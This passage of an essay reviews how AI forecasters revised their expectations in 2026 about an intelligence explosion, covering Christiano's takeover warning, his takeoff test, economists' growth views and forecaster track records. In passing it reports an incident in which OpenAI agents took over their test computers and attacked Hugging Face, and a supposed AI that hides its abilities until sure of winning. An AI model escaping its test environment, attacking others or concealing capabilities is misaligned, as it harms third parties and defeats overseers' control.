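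Two weeks after Patel's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof, which is written in a language that a computer can check, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In Scott Alexander's old illustration of a hard takeoff, an AI goes from being as clever as a cow to proving the same theorem in a month, whereas this proof, if it holds up, came after years of visible progress.

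Some of Patel's readers were unconvinced. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered one who used AI at work every day and saw no sign of it. Patel accepted that today's models can't replace office workers, and still thought they were held back by their inability to learn on the job. But he had changed his mind about AI research, which he now considered an exception.

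### Christiano's warning and his 2018 test

In early November, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking only for himself. In the first lecture, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months, though he put much of the risk later. The next evening he said six to eighteen months, as quoted in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

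Mowshowitz accurately summarizes Christiano as warning of very rapid progress and possible takeover within six to twelve months, but the word "possible" is important. In the transcript *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano puts the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. He sees perhaps one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development. He told his Toronto audience that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make takeover about a coin flip. Multiplying the one-in-three chance by the coin flip gives about 17%, so his figures are consistent.

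In 2022 he had given transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. Moving to a one-in-three chance within a year is a very large change, even allowing for different definitions and for his condition that nobody slows down. He based it on evidence from the previous three to six months, especially that AI was beginning to automate its own development. Like Patel, he pointed to mathematics, where he thought AI had brought more advances in October than the previous decade had. He called this a warning shot for machine learning. He admitted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more investment.

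It is less clear that his view of takeoff changed. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described the same world in 2016. The timing matters to his own definition, though. By his 2018 test, a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Suppose that output grows 3% a year until the end of 2026. For the takeoff to count as gradual, growth from then on would have to be this high:

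| First one-year doubling begins in | Yearly growth needed from January 2027 until then |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | 83% |
| January 2029 | 37% |
| January 2030 | 25% |
| January 2031 | 19% |

If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and the economy begins doubling every year soon afterwards, the takeoff will be sudden by Christiano's test, even with the fastest plausible growth in 2027. In 2021 he also called it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before humans lost control, and a takeover in 2027 would almost certainly come before any such year. Yudkowsky had predicted that world output would stay on trend until an abrupt end.

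The economy might not respond so quickly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an explosion of AI capabilities is already happening. But they think growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, and they suggest 4–5% as a baseline for advanced economies. At that rate, output would double every 14 to 18 years, and neither of the doublings in Christiano's test would occur. If growth then accelerated slowly over decades, the takeoff would count as gradual under the test even if AI had surpassed every human expert within a year. The test measures what Davidson called a takeoff in impact, while Christiano's warning is about a takeoff in capabilities.

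The events of 2026 also support part of Christiano's older picture. AI sped up research before taking it over, and there have been warning signs. Christiano compared a takeover attempt with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their test and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to the summary of his lectures, the main things the agents lacked were the ambition to take over fully and a view of humans as obstacles. Yudkowsky expected a system to hide its abilities until it was sure of winning, and such a system would not have caused an incident like this. Despite these warnings, Christiano told Patel there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth".

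### Late updates from shared evidence

Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction, but months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their research, and he asked why people hadn't believed it until METR's staff confirmed it. He had made large changes to his own forecasts earlier and called his response to the report minor. His complaint is fair about people who had ignored the companies, but the companies profit from such claims, and METR had found in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It was reasonable to wait for an outsider to check the claims, even if the outsider could then publish only part of what it saw.

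In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz also wrote that some people were now changing their forecasts too much, and that this was only partly because they were catching up. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

The number of people who changed their minds at once makes the case look stronger than it is, because they were not reacting independently. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as the biggest reason for its change, and Patel's essay cites it too. Patel wrote much of that essay with help from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, according to Mother Jones. These are well-informed people, but agreement among four of them is much weaker evidence than four separate findings. The Mother Jones article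 quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but it describes the usual view among AI safety researchers as less extreme, with the worst risks more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Those who did not expect an explosion soon

One skeptic of an intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones, told his readers that METR's report "is missing too much", and the redactions make that hard to dispute. Naam, writing the same month, said that the AI in use inside OpenAI and Google is far less capable than the forecasts imply. He said the forecasters had often been stunningly accurate but had built their models without real-world data, and he wanted them to use such data now that it existed. Naam and the forecasters can both be partly right, because the forecasts depend on what companies will do with unreleased models, while his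 data show what staff had recently done with existing ones.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania conceded that the people who expected AI to improve very quickly had clearly been right. He wrote that this made it more puzzling that growth, jobs and daily life had changed so little, and he still takes this as a sign that the disruption may be slow to come. The economist Noah Smith cares less about the dispute because, as he argued on his blog Noahpinion, ordinary progress would make AI superhuman within a few years anyway.

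On 27 November, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil that Patel had expected to be a debate. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even a 20% chance was high enough that the world needed a plan. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. For 2027, he predicted AI that could beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence.

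If Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion before 2029 is taken as exactly 50%, it is 2.5 times Erdil's 20%, while the absence of an explosion would be 1.6 times as probable on Erdil's forecast as on Kokotajlo's. Even the 1.6 ratio would be stronger evidence than the olympiad bet would have produced if no AI had won gold, and people will know by January 2029 whether an explosion happened. Mowshowitz expects that, if 2027 passes quietly, some people will call everyone who warned about it discredited. But even if there is no explosion before 2029, a forecaster at 50% should lose little credit to one at 20%, because the ratio is only 1.6.

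Sacks and Yudkowsky made their best-known recent statements about takeoff in the summer of 2025, and Andreessen made his, about DeepSeek, in January 2025. All of these came before anyone had measured AI speeding up research at a leading company, so they can't show how any of the three interprets that evidence.

### How groups of forecasters did

People who announce a change of mind are unusual, so a broader comparison is useful. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress in an October 2026 article, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress most, as did the general public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than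 it was. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He correctly predicted that AI would keep improving through larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and better software for agents, but by late 2026 AI had passed the numbers he gave for a continuing trend. He chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months is a short period, so a habitually optimistic company head may have looked accurate only because progress happened to be fast. The February grading of *AI 2027* is a useful check on his results, because there progress was slower than the scenario had depicted.

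These scores concern timelines and can't show whether progress was gradual or sudden, because a forecaster who extends a steady trend too cautiously can miss by as much as one who is surprised by a jump. When superforecasters say an explosion is unlikely, though, the scores give some reason for caution about relying on their reputation for good judgment, which they earned on questions where the past is a good guide.
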